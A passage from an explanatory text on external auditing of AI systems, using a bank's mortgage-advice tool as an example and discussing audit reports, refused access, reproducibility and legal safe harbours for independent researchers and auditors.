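| Conflicts of interest | The bank pays a fixed fee, equal to 3% of the auditor's yearly income; one team member left the bank in 2024 |
| Recommendations | Make the output filter check the customer's own income, then repeat the test |

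The auditor should list refused access separately from undecided points, because some points remain undecided through no one's fault. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That rule would be unfair to the bank here, because its supplier refused access, but the auditor could recommend a contract that guarantees access for the next audit.

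The report should also contain enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. Even a redacted public version should keep the list of access the auditor was refused, or readers would assume the auditor had checked everything.

### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers who test a system without the company's invitation can choose their own questions and publish what they find. But a researcher who pretends to be 200 mortgage customers with different incomes might breach the bank's terms of use, and the bank could close the accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of such consequences discourages people from testing AI products or releasing the results.

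The recommended safe harbour is a rule that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they acted in good faith, reported dangerous flaws responsibly and avoided taking or misusing sensitive data. They would not get blanket immunity, and a court could decide afterwards whether they had met these conditions.

Researchers who test AI systems have only patchy protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it was written with security flaws in mind, not biased or harmful advice from AI systems.

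Invited auditors can face lawsuits too. If a critical report lowered a company's share price, the company might sue an auditor with far less money to defend itself. Fearing this, some auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But if the law protected auditors too broadly, people harmed by a system that had passed a careless audit might be unable to hold either the developer or the auditor liable. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the protection to apply only to auditors who follow established good practice.

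Companies can protect researchers without waiting for a law. Many already publish rules for reporting security flaws, and the bank could do the same for bad mortgage advice. It could provide test accounts, name a contact and promise not to suspend or sue anyone who follows the rules. A researcher with a test account might have entered a couple's two incomes and found the fault before a customer did.
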